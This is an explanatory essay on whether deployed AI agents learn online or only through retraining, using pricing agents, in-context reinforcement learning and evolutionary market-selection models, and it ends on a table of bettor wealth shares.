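# Whether deployed AI agents learn in use or only when retrained, and what that leaves for competition to select

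## What it means for a deployed agent to learn

An AI agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or firm, for example by setting prices, placing bids, answering customers or writing code. Some agents update their own stored numbers after every result. Many newer ones run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, and their weights (the numbers inside the network) usually stay the same between releases. These agents' behaviour can still change in use, because the model's output depends on the text it receives. The question of whether an agent learns is therefore clear only if it specifies what changes, when, and who decides. The answer matters for competition because firms keep agents that make money and replace those that lose it, and what this can favour over time depends on how the agents differ and what a copy inherits from its original.

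### Two sellers

Take two shops that sell similar headphones online, each of which leaves its pricing to software.

The first shop uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and reward that economists often use to study pricing algorithms. The program keeps a table. A row stands for a situation, for instance the prices both shops charged last period. A column stands for a price the program could charge now, and the number in a cell estimates the profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. After each sale (strictly, each pricing period) the program corrects the one cell it has just tried:

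new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + γ × highest value in the next situation's row)

The discount factor γ weighs future profit against present profit. The learning rate α controls the weight on new information, according to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026). *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) uses a rate of 0.15, so if a cell holds 10 and the latest estimate is 14, the cell moves only to 10.6. The program usually charges the price with the highest value in its row, but it occasionally tries a price at random because it would otherwise learn nothing about prices it has never charged. Such small corrections take time to add up, and *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* counts a run as settled only once each seller's preferred price has stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row.

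The second shop uses a language model to set its prices, and we can model it on the sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). In each period, the model receives a prompt with an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the cost of the product, and a log of all sellers' prices and the shop's own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. The prompt also includes the "plans and insights" that the model wrote in the previous period. The model then writes new notes and sets a price. Its weights never change. Each call is a separate computation with, as Fish and colleagues put it, "no persistent memory between them", and the notes are presented to the model as files from "a previous copy of yourself". If the rival cuts its price on Tuesday, the second shop may well cut its own on Wednesday, but deleting the log and the notes would return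 the shop to its starting state.

### Terms

A *policy* is the rule that gives an agent's next action from the information it currently has, including any history it can see. The first shop's policy sits in its table (find the row, charge the price with the highest value, sometimes try another), so the policy changes as the cells change. The second shop's policy is the model together with the code that feeds it. As the log changes, so do the prices, but the rule for getting from log to price stays the same. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, use the word more broadly. They count the prompt and the memory among the things that define a policy, so for them a new note makes a new policy. The narrower usage is helpful because it separates the rule from the material it works on, and a firm can copy either without the other.

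A *learning rule* is a fixed procedure by which past results change later behaviour, whether by altering weights, tables or text. The formula above is an example. Gao and colleagues write the general case as a function, f(Π, τ, r) = Π′, which takes the present agent Π, the record τ of what it did and the feedback r it got, and returns a changed agent Π′. The second shop can also have a learning rule, even though nothing rewrites its weights, because theorists have proved that a network with fixed weights can implement one.

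A *learning disposition* is a learning rule regarded as a trait that copies of an agent can inherit. Two Q-learning programs with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.3 have different dispositions even when their Q-tables are identical. Such differences are easy to produce. In the model in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), each player chooses a program's learning rate, exploration rate (how often it tries a random price) and discount factor, then lets it compete.

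The first shop uses *online learning*, which updates stored values or weights from each new result while the agent is in use. The second shop runs a *frozen model*, whose weights do not change between releases. Anthropic promises its customers frozen weights. Its *Model IDs and versioning* page says that the company never updates the weights behind an existing model name and that an updated version gets a new name. The same page adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change, which sometimes causes small differences in behaviour. Customers may notice these differences even though the model has not learned anything.

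*In-context adaptation* is a change in a frozen model's behaviour caused by the history or instructions in its current input, as when the second shop cuts its price because the log shows a cheaper rival. *Memory* is text or records kept from one session and shown to the model in a later one. If one trading run is a session, the notes passed from period to period within it are context, and they become memory when the shop saves them and opens next week's run with them. The *harness* is the prompts, tools and code around a model that determine what it sees and what it can do. Here the harness makes the log 100 periods long rather than ten. A *reset* is the loss of accumulated history when a session ends or someone clears the context.

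Both sellers adapt, and both use history. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that conventional learning programs compress their histories into weights, running averages or cumulative losses. A language-model seller can base its price on something less compressed, such as a written guess about how the rival will respond to a price cut.

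### Four places where behaviour can change

| Where the change happens | What triggers it | How long it takes | Who controls it | Does a copy inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values or weights, updated in use | Each new result, such as a period's profit | One step per result; often many thousands of steps before behaviour settles | The learning rule, within settings that the firm or its software supplier chose | The learning rule, yes; the learned values only if the firm copies the current table or weights too |
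| Context within a session | New text or figures in the model's input | The next call to the model | Whoever builds the harness decides what enters; customers and rivals supply much of the content | Not unless someone copies the context; a fresh copy starts after a reset |
| Memory and harness between sessions | A note saved from a session, or an edit to prompts, tools or code | From one session to the next | The firm that runs the agent, its memory supplier, or the agent within limits they set | Yes, if the firm copies the files or connects the copy to the same store |
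| Weights at a new release | The developer's decision to train and release a new version | Hours to months | The developer of the model | Yes, for every copy that runs on the new version |

The two middle rows correspond roughly to a distinction in *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) between improvement during a task and improvement that carries over to later tasks. How much of this counts as learning is partly a matter of convention. Gao and colleagues call agents "self-evolving" only if their updates have a lasting effect on their policy, which excludes temporary responses to an instruction. By that standard, a seller that reacts to its log and then loses the log is not self-evolving, even if it priced well in the meantime.

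An agent with frozen weights can keep what it finds out in memory. *Memento-Skills* (2026) says most language-model agents run frozen because continual weight updates are costly and complex, and proposes storing their experience outside the model instead. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this kind of memory on simulated bank-customer requests. After each conversation, the agent found out whether it had succeeded and, in one condition, also received the correct solution to any task it had failed. It then wrote a short rule to an external store that it could search in later conversations. The researchers also had each of two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, read the finished store that the other had built. Both did better than they had without memory, by 22.4 percentage points for Mistral Large and 6.6 for Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers work for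 a company that makes memory systems, so they have a stake in the result. They also cite earlier work in which a plain transfer of one model's memory left another worse off than no memory at all. Still, the experiment shows that agents can pass on lessons stored as text without transferring any weights.

In that system, whatever one agent writes to the store becomes available to every agent connected to it. If a firm runs all its agents on one shared store, they soon have the same memories, and competition cannot select among them by what they remember.

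A developer's *update procedure* is its routine for collecting data, changing an agent, testing it and releasing the result. The *retraining cycle* is the period from one release of changed weights to the next. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, summarizes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. In this order, users interact with a model only after its training has ended.

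The cycle can be short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, can release an improved version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from live use, turns users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts the weights, runs its tests and then deploys the new version. This is Cursor's own account. Although the company calls the method "real-time", it belongs in the bottom row of the table, because the weights that users meet stay fixed until a batch of results has gone through training and a test. The first shop's Q-table, by contrast, changes after a single sale, and no one checks the change first. Speed alone does not separate the two cases, since a slow trader with a Q-table might make fewer updates in a day than Cursor makes releases.

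### What selection requires

*Selection* is a change in a population that occurs because some variants are kept and copied more than others. (Economists who study learning in games also speak of a learning rule "selecting" an outcome. Bichler and colleagues use the word that way, to mean that the rule determines which prices a market ends up at. No population of variants need come into it.)

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of the conditions for evolution by natural selection. He reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: variation (individuals differ), differential propagation (different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates), and heredity (parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations). Lewontin held that any entities that meet these conditions may evolve. He specified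 no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would do as well as genes. Copying a prompt file therefore counts as inheritance too.

Suppose a retailer uses ten agents to price ten similar products, one agent per product. At the end of each quarter, it shuts down the agent that earned least and replaces it with a copy of the one that earned most. The population has variation if the agents differ, say in their prompts. It has heredity if the copy resembles its original more than it resembles an agent picked at random from the ten. It has differential propagation because, after one quarter, the best variant runs two of the ten products and the worst runs none.

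Philosophers of biology have tightened the conditions since 1970, and three points from Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) apply to the retailer. First, success need not be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is inherited, height spreads, even if being tall brings no advantage in the next generation. Likewise, the copied pricing agent may earn no more than the others next quarter, but the population will still have changed. Second, dropping the worst agents is not enough by itself. A retailer that closed one agent each quarter and copied none would have a single agent left after nine quarters and would never have produced a new one. Third, it makes no theoretical difference whether the selection is natural or made by a manager.

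The third condition is the easiest to assume without evidence. An agent can come top because its product had a lucky quarter, and copying it then changes the population for reasons unrelated to how the agent prices. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for this. In its two markets, new agents with altered copies of prompts from the five most profitable survivors replaced those that went bankrupt. In the neutral control, the experimenters removed two agents per round at random and also drew the parents at random, which kept variation and heredity but removed the link to success. Agents varied and inherited only the system prompt (the standing instruction to the model). They had neither feedback nor memory, so they learned nothing individually, and the market could select only among fixed policies.

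### The question, stated precisely

Selection on learning dispositions requires three conditions, not all of which the retailer's routine guarantees. The agents must differ in how they learn, not just in what they currently do. Copies must keep that difference. Profits must depend on it within the *selection interval*, the time an agent runs before the firm uses its results to decide whether to keep, copy or replace it.

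What a copied agent inherits depends on what the retailer copies. Suppose the retailer's best agent is a Q-learning program with an unusually high learning rate. If the retailer installs the program with its original settings and a starting table, the copy inherits the high learning rate but has to find its prices again. If the retailer copies the current table and leaves updating on, the copy inherits both the learning rate and what the original learned. If the retailer copies the table but turns updating off, only the policy survives, and the learning rate that produced it disappears from the population, however much it contributed to the profit.

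Variation in how agents learn is harder to locate when the sellers are language models. Ten agents that run on the same frozen model share whatever learning rule its weights carry. They can still learn differently if their harnesses show them logs of different lengths or save different notes, and a copy keeps that difference if the harness is copied too. A difference in the weights requires another model or release, and comes from the developer's update procedure. Competition among developers might favour some update procedures, at a pace set by how long customers take to switch.

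## How a model with fixed weights can still follow a learning rule

Ten pricing agents running on one frozen model share whatever learning rule its weights carry. Frozen weights can carry a learning rule because the rule can stay fixed while the behaviour it produces changes. In the theory of repeated games, a learning algorithm and a fixed strategy are both rules for choosing the next action from the history of play.

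### Strategies and learning algorithms

A repeated game is one that the same players play many times, such as two shops setting prices every day. A strategy is a plan that gives the probability of each action after every possible history of play. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, write this as a map from finite histories to probability distributions over actions. A player can choose a strategy before the first round, never revise it, and still act differently in every round, because the history keeps growing.

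Now compare the definition of a learning algorithm in *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026):

p(t) = F(own actions and payoffs in periods 1 to t − 1)

Here p(t) is the probability distribution from which the player draws its next action. The record leaves out the rivals' moves, but otherwise this is again a strategy.

Learning programs rarely store their whole history, which makes them look more different from fixed strategies than they are. The Q-learning shop keeps only its table. Write s₁ for the starting table, h₁ for what happened in the first period and U for the update formula. Then s₂ = U(s₁, h₁), s₃ = U(U(s₁, h₁), h₂), and so on, so the table in any period is a function of the starting table and the record so far. The program picks its price from the table, so the price is a function of them too. Anyone with the starting table, the settings and a full log of prices and profits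 could rebuild every cell and work out what the program would do next. This holds even if the program explores at random, because a strategy may give probabilities and the log shows which prices the program tried.

Conversely, we can treat any strategy as a program with an internal state, where the state is the history itself and each update adds the latest entry. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a frozen agent this way. The agent's action depends on fixed parameters, the present situation and a context, and after each step the context gains an entry that records the situation, the action and the reward. The weights fix the function from context to action, so the action can still change as the context grows. We can say the agent's policy changed if we count its stored numbers as part of the rule; otherwise, only its history changed.

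### Two prices and a reset

*Multiplicative weights* is a learning rule simple enough to work by hand. The agent gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the profit the action has earned, or would have earned, so far. Take a shop that can charge a low or a high price, with a learning rate of 0.5. If L and H are the total past profits of the two prices, then

P(low) = e^(0.5L) / (e^(0.5L) + e^(0.5H))

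The shop has to know what it would have earned at the price it did not charge. Bichler and colleagues note that a seller can work this out if it observes the rival's price and knows how profit depends on both prices.

Suppose the low price does better for two rounds and the high price does better in the third.

| After round | Profit (low, high) | P(low), full log | P(low), log cleared after round 2 |
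|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.73, then 0.50 once the log is cleared |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.62 | 0.38 |

With the full log, L = 2 and H = 1, so P(low) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.65) = 0.62. If someone clears the log after round two, L = 0 and H = 1, so P(low) = 1 / (1 + 1.65) = 0.38. The shop is now more likely to choose the high price, although the market and the formula are the same.

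A programmer could build this shop in two ways. One version learns online by keeping two numbers, both starting at 1, and multiplying each by e^(0.5 × profit) after every round. The other keeps only the log and applies the formula to it afresh every round, as a frozen model would. In every round, the two versions have the same probability of charging each price, so no customer or rival could tell them apart.

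The version with stored numbers loses some information. Its next probability depends only on the last one and the latest profits. For example, a probability of 0.73 and profits of (0, 1) give 0.62, whatever came before. If profits depend only on the shop's own price and the rival's, this makes multiplicative weights an example of what Dimou and McAvoy call a reactive learning strategy, in which the next set of probabilities depends on the player's previous set and the opponent's latest move. They show that every such strategy is an ordinary strategy with its history "rolled up" into something the player carries from round to round. As a result, if two histories lead to the same probabilities at one point, they lead to the same probabilities in every later round, provided the opponent plays the same way from then on. A shop that has recorded one win for each price and a new shop both have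 a probability of 0.50, so they respond identically to the same later results. A language model with the full log in its prompt could treat the two cases differently.

### How training puts a learning rule into weights

In the example, a programmer wrote the formula, but a network can also acquire one through training. By 1990, researchers had reported networks that kept improving at new tasks while their weights stayed constant. In 2016, two groups extended this idea to reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The method became known as meta-reinforcement learning.

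In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries internal numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step the network received the present situation, its own last action and the reward for that action. Some of its tasks were multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines, in which the player repeatedly chooses among arms that pay out with unknown probabilities. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights over many randomly generated bandits to raise the total reward from a whole run on each. The best arm differed from one bandit to the next, so the network could not do well by always favoring the same arm, and its weights had to encode a way to find the best arm in each bandit.

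When the trained network played new bandits, only its hidden state changed. With five arms and 100 pulls, it earned 78.7 on average. Random choice earned 49.9, and the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for a closely related version of the problem, earned 78.3. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. Duan and colleagues also had a network search for a target in small mazes, visiting each maze twice. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first visit and 39.1 on the second, although it occasionally did not retain the target's location and searched again.

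In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a recurrent network for 20,000 episodes, each with a new two-armed bandit and 100 pulls. They then froze the weights by setting the training algorithm's learning rate to zero and ran 300 more episodes. The frozen network lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed methods for such problems, but more than the Gittins index. Such a system has two learning rules. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls them the outer loop, which shapes the weights during training, and the inner loop, which runs in the network's changing activity and can continue after the weights are frozen. Wang and colleagues stress that the inner rule can differ greatly from the outer one, even in its effective learning rate and its way of exploring. Copying the weights therefore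 also copies the learning disposition they hold.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, reached the same result by a different method. They first ran ordinary reinforcement learning programs on many separate tasks and saved each program's whole learning history. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict a program's next action from the history up to that point. Because the programs improved over time, a network that predicts them well has to produce actions slightly better than those in its context. Much like the game theorists, they reason that any agent's actions are a function of its past experience, and they call a policy that depends on a long enough history an "algorithm".

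One of the tasks Laskin and colleagues used was a dark room, a nine-by-nine grid with an invisible goal. The transformer received only its own position as input and had 20 steps per episode. With its weights fixed, it got better at reaching the goal from one episode to the next. It needed less experience than the program it had imitated, though that program's final performance was slightly better. They also trained a second transformer on expert play only, and it failed to explore or improve in most of the tasks. Both transformers were the same kind of network and were trained by the same method, so the difference must come from the data. A network that has only imitated expert play does not learn the process of becoming skilled.

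Researchers now call this kind of behaviour *in-context reinforcement learning*. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as solving new tasks without parameter updates, by conditioning on context such as the agent's record of its own actions and observations. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) includes agents built on language models, and defines the category by the channel through which the agent adapts, regardless of whether the context holds numbers, images or words.

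*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for a language model doing practical work. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, 109 tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in one code library, handling files through a suite of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and repairing queries to one database. The tasks in each setting came one after another, and the researchers scored the model on each task before anything from that task could enter its context or weights.

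| What could change between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 27.1% or 37.0%, depending on the training method |
| Context only (past attempts kept) | 43.5% to 49.4%, depending on which attempts were kept |
| Context and weights | 44.5% to 51.6% |

The frozen model with a record of past attempts did better than the model that trained during the run but kept no record. However, this result comes from one small model on short runs of 21 to 44 tasks, and on the longest run, the database, the better training method finished slightly ahead of the frozen model (33.1% against 32.7%). The frozen model made 16 attempts at a time, and the harness used the scores to decide which attempts to keep, so part of the learning rule was in the harness rather than the weights.

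### Is this learning, or only conditioning on input?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the model has learned. A pocket calculator gives a new answer when we type in new numbers, but nobody says it has learned. On this view, a frozen model with a longer log is also just a fixed function with a new input.

Taken strictly, this objection would also mean that a Q-learning program does not learn, since its code is fixed and its table is an input that the code reads. If responding to a changed log does not count as learning, it is hard to see why responding to a changed table should. Appealing to brains does not help the objection either, because *Dynamical learning of dynamics* (2019), a study of fixed-weight networks that learn by imitation, cites neurobiological experiments which indicate that fast learning can occur with static weights.

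Behaviour can depend on history without any learning. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, uses history in every round but is no better at the game after a thousand rounds than after one. A Q-learning program behaves similarly once its owner switches off updating. The programs in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* base each price on last period's prices, so with updating off, they still react to a rival's price cut, but they react the same way every time, however badly that reaction turned out before.

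We can distinguish these cases from learning by behaviour alone, using two tests. The first is whether the agent acts differently in the same situation when its past results are different. The second is whether that difference makes it perform better than the same agent would without that history. An agent that passes both tests is following a learning rule.

Multiplicative weights responds to past results, as the 0.62 and the 0.38 show. It also improves wherever past profits predict future ones. But if the better price alternated every day, the shop would keep favouring the price that did better the day before, and would do worse than if it chose by coin toss. Whether a rule counts as learning therefore depends on the environment, and a claim that an agent "learns" should specify which environment it means.

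Some of the experiments above already include the comparison this test needs. When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance, so it had been using its results and not just the passage of time. Laskin and colleagues started two transformers with the same stretch of history from a partly trained program. Although both conditioned on that history, only the transformer trained on learning histories learned from it, improving until it was close to optimal. The one trained on expert play stayed at roughly the program's level.

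Laskin and colleagues have evidence that the network does more than recognise a training task and repeat the behaviour that suited it. In their training bandits the rewards lay mostly under odd-numbered arms, and in the test they lay mostly under even-numbered ones, so a network that repeated familiar answers would have chosen badly. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, the method whose histories it had trained on. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that the "only plausible explanation" seems to be a reinforcement learning process inside the forward pass, the single run of the network from input to output. That may be a little strong. The test rules out memorised answers, but the new task was still a ten-armed bandit, and the recurrent network that Laskin and colleagues trained with *RL²* handled the reversal less well. *TR-ICRL* (2026)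 still calls the internal process a hypothesis. The behavioural test does not depend on what that process is, because a firm that compares agents by profit observes only what they do and what it earns.

Language models can pass the test in one place and fail it in another. In the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the model with past attempts in its context almost stopped looking up the documentation of the apps, finished sooner and succeeded more often. On the database tasks it also took shortcuts, and increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to check it. Under the two settings in which the harness kept failed attempts as well as successful ones, its success there was 28.5% and 27.9%, against 28.5% with no history at all. Its behaviour had changed with experience and its results had not improved. (Frozen language models also adapt in simulated price competition, as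 Bichler and colleagues found.)

### Finite context and resets

A frozen model can learn only from what fits into its context. Laskin and colleagues also varied how much history the transformer could take in. It began to improve when the context covered about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes. Shorter contexts held too little history to compare one attempt with the next. Longer contexts also cost more to process, so whoever pays for the computation has a reason to keep them short.

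A short log can be misleading as well as incomplete. If the two-price shop keeps only the last two rounds, its log after round three holds one win for each price, and P(low) is 0.50 instead of 0.62. Dropping an old win for the low price changes the probabilities exactly as another win for the high price would, even though nothing has happened in the market.

*Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) uses a result by Schneider and Vodrahalli to show how badly an agent can do in the worst case when its log holds only recent rounds. It measures this by *regret*, the gap between what the best single action would have earned over the whole game and what the agent earned. Suppose the game lasts T rounds and the log holds the last T/10. If the agent applies multiplicative weights to whatever is in the log, its regret can grow in proportion to T, so it may fall behind by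 a steady amount per round and never catch up. If it instead clears the log every T/10 rounds, its regret grows only with the square root of T. Clearing the log divides the game into ten blocks, and the agent has the full history of each block as it plays, so its regret per block is of order √(T/10) and the total over ten blocks is at most a multiple of √T.

So regularly resetting the log can be safer than using a sliding one, which is what the sellers tested by Fish and colleagues had. The result assumes the worst possible sequence of profits, which a real market may not produce, and a language model may not weigh its log the way multiplicative weights does. Still, the result shows that how a log drops old entries matters, as well as its length.

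More history does not always help, even when it fits in the context. *TR-ICRL* describes performance as rising steadily with context length, provided the content stays relevant. The 2016 maze network is an older counterexample. It was trained with two visits per maze, and when Duan and colleagues let it make five, its average route lengthened from 39.1 steps on the second visit to 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 on the next three. The rule in its weights seems to have worked for little more than the two visits it was trained on.

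Wang and colleagues cleared the hidden state at the start of every episode, and Duan and colleagues cleared it whenever the network moved to a new bandit or maze. After this reset, a frozen network that has just learned which arm of a bandit gives the most reward still has its learning rule, but it starts the next bandit with none of what it learned. How much this loss affects an agent's survival depends on how often resets occur relative to the selection interval.

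A new copy of the two-price shop likewise starts at 0.50, even if the original was at 0.62, unless someone gives it the log or the two totals that summarize it. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran a model with a record and one without, both with the same weights. The model without a record therefore had whatever ability to learn from experience the other showed, but it couldn't carry that experience from one task to the next, so it was no better prepared for its last task than for its first.

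## When selection favours learners over fixed policies

An ability to learn can spread only if it raises earnings within the selection interval. Theorists study this with models that have two timescales. Agents learn on the fast timescale while their learning rules stay the same, and the rules whose users earned more become more common on the slow one. Which rule spreads can depend on how much agents can learn within one selection interval.

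### Two clocks

The economics paper *Muddling Through* contains a "two-tiered" model in which agents learn to play a game while evolution acts on their learning rules. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to pairs of players who meet repeatedly.

The main example is the donation game. In each round, each player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2, or refuse. If both give, each gains 1, and if both refuse, neither gains anything. If only one gives, that player loses 1 and the other gains 2, so in any single round a player does better by refusing.

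A player's policy consists of five probabilities of giving, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Players start with random policies. At each learning step, a player shifts one of these probabilities by a random amount of up to 0.1 and keeps the change if the new policy would do better against the opponent's current one.

McAvoy and colleagues compare two learning rules that differ in what "better" means. *Selfish learning* keeps a change if it raises the player's own payoff. *Fairness-mediated team learning*, or FMTL, switches between two tests. With probability ω it keeps a change if it raises the players' combined payoff, and otherwise it keeps a change only if it narrows the gap between their payoffs. The probability depends on the present gap:

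ω = e^(−gap² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the player's tolerance of inequality, which the researchers set to 0.1 for the donation game. When the payoffs are equal, ω is 1 and the player considers only their total. When they differ by 0.1, ω is 0.61. When they differ by 0.3, ω is 0.01 and the player considers almost only the difference.

When two selfish learners met, most of 100,000 simulated runs ended with both refusing, and only about 6% ended with both giving. When an FMTL player replaced one of them, most pairs ended up giving. This seems to happen because the players' payoffs are equal when both refuse, so the FMTL player tries to raise the total and occasionally gives, which lowers its own payoff at first. Once it gives mainly in response to giving, the selfish opponent earns more by giving too, and so switches. The fairness test protects the FMTL player from exploitation. Without it, players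 who cared only about the total tended to give unconditionally while their selfish partners refused.

The slow clock works on averages. Write a_FS for the payoff of an FMTL player against a selfish one after n learning steps, and likewise for the other pairings. If x is the share of FMTL players in a large population that pairs up at random, the two rules earn on average

f_F = x·a_FF + (1 − x)·a_FS
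f_S = x·a_SF + (1 − x)·a_SS

and the share changes according to the *replicator equation*:

dx/dt = x(f_F − f̄), where f̄ = x·f_F + (1 − x)·f_S

This is the same as dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_F − f_S). A rule spreads whenever it earns more than its rival, and fastest when both are common.

Which rule wins depends on the number of learning steps, n. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning earns more whatever rule the partner uses, so it takes over, although everyone would earn more if everyone used FMTL. With somewhat more steps, whichever rule is common enough at the start wins. From about 60 steps, FMTL spreads from any starting share, and in the simulations it took over even when only one player in a thousand used it at the start. In every game the researchers studied, a selfish learner paired with an FMTL learner earned at least as much as its partner. Selfish learning can still die out,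 because the replicator equation compares average earnings over all pairings, and selfish learners do badly with each other.

The outcome also depends on the game. In the hero game, for example, both players gain if one gives way, but each would rather be the one who gains more. Two selfish learners already reach the highest combined payoff, though they may share it unfairly, and FMTL cannot invade even after long learning. Fairness by itself does not change average payoffs, so selection does not favour it.

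All of these players learn, so the model shows which of two learning rules spreads but doesn't test whether learning beats a fixed policy. It also understates the losses from learning in two ways. The players can tell whether a change would help without trying it and bearing the loss. And a_FS is the payoff a pair has reached after n steps, whereas a firm's accounts would include all the agent's losses before that point.

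The two rules in this model differ in kind, but learning dispositions can also differ by degree, as learning rates do. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) applies the same two timescales to a single number, how sensitive players are to payoff differences. At very low sensitivity, a player switches strategies almost at random, and at high sensitivity, it switches only to better ones.

### Traders with different beliefs

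A securities market allows a cleaner comparison between learners and fixed policies, because profits and losses change traders' wealth directly. Traders are not copied, so a trader's share of total wealth takes the place of a variant's share of the population.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, explain the mechanism with a small example. In each period, one of two things happens, A with probability ρ or B with probability 1 − ρ. Traders can buy one claim that pays out after A and another that pays out after B. Every trader reinvests the same fraction β of wealth and divides it between the claims in proportion to belief. A trader who thinks A has a 60% chance puts 60% of the stake on A. If the claim on A costs q, a trader with wealth w and belief ρ_i has βρ_i·w/q after A has happened. All traders face the same q, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

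after A: new wealth ratio = (ρ_i / ρ_j) × old wealth ratio
after B: new wealth ratio = ((1 − ρ_i) / (1 − ρ_j)) × old wealth ratio

Relative wealth therefore follows relative accuracy. Over many periods, what counts is the average logarithm of these factors. A trader with belief ρ_i falls behind one who knows the truth by

I(ρ_i) = ρ ln(ρ/ρ_i) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ_i))

log units per period. This quantity, called *relative entropy*, is zero only if the belief is correct.

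The general result assumes that markets are complete, meaning traders can buy a claim on every possible outcome, and that the total amount of goods stays within fixed bounds. For accuracy alone to decide who survives, traders must also be equally patient. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, ln β_i − I(ρ_i), where β_i measures patience and I(ρ_i) measures error in beliefs, and show that anyone whose index is below the highest vanishes in the long run. Patience can therefore make up for error. When the true probability is 0.7, a trader who believes 0.6 and reinvests 98% of wealth each period drives out a trader who knows the truth and reinvests 95%, because the extra saving adds 0.031 log units a period and the error subtracts only 0.022.

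*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) considers traders who learn as Bayesians, starting with probabilities over possible descriptions of the world and revising them as evidence comes in. All else equal, the market selects for Bayesians whose starting set includes the truth. Among them, it selects for those with fewer numbers to estimate, because they learn faster (Blume and Easley, 2006, *The Market Organism*).

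A market can behave like a learner even if no trader in it learns. Suppose every trader holds a different fixed belief. After each event, wealth moves towards the traders who thought it likely. Blume and Easley point out that the wealth shares change by the same formula a Bayesian would use to revise the probabilities of rival theories. Prices move too, because they are wealth-weighted averages of belief. Competition among fixed policies can therefore move prices towards the truth, but in this example no closer to it than the best belief already present, so an adaptive trader has room to win only if every fixed belief is wrong.

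Which traders survive depends heavily on several of the assumptions. In incomplete markets, an over-optimistic trader may save too much and end up with nearly all the wealth, while better-informed traders sensibly consume more and see their share shrink. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) finds that the hypothesis holds when endowments or relative risk aversion are bounded but cannot be extended much further. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that attitudes to risk affect survival when each trader is tiny compared with the market, which limits Blume and Easley's conclusion that they play no part.

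### A coin that lands heads seven times in ten

Take two bettors who start with equal wealth and reinvest all of it on each toss of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. The fixed bettor always believes 0.6. Its loss per toss, compared with a bettor who knows the truth, is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.1079 − 0.0863 = 0.0216

log units, so its wealth falls behind by about 2% a toss.

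The learner uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate, a standard rule for guessing the probability of heads from a tally:

estimate = (heads so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1)

It starts at 0.5, moves to 0.75 if the first toss is heads, and after 35 heads in 50 tosses stands at 0.696. The typical error shrinks as the tally grows, and after the first few tosses the expected loss on toss t is close to 1/(2t). Adding up the losses gives a total after T tosses of about

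½ ln T − 0.274

The fixed bettor's total loss grows at a constant rate, while the learner's grows more and more slowly, so the learner must eventually have the smaller total. The table shows when this happens and gives the wealth shares that the average losses imply.

| Tosses | Fixed bettor's loss | Learner's loss | Learner's share of their joint wealth | Learner's loss if reset every 50 tosses | Its share if reset |
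|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 31% | 1.29 | 31% |
| 50 | 1.08 | 1.68 | 35% | 1.68 | 35% |
| 92 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 50% | 3.28 | 22% |
| 250 | 5.40 | 2.49 | 95% | 8.41 | 5% |
| 500 | 10.80 | 2.83 | over 99.9% | 16.82 | 0.2% |

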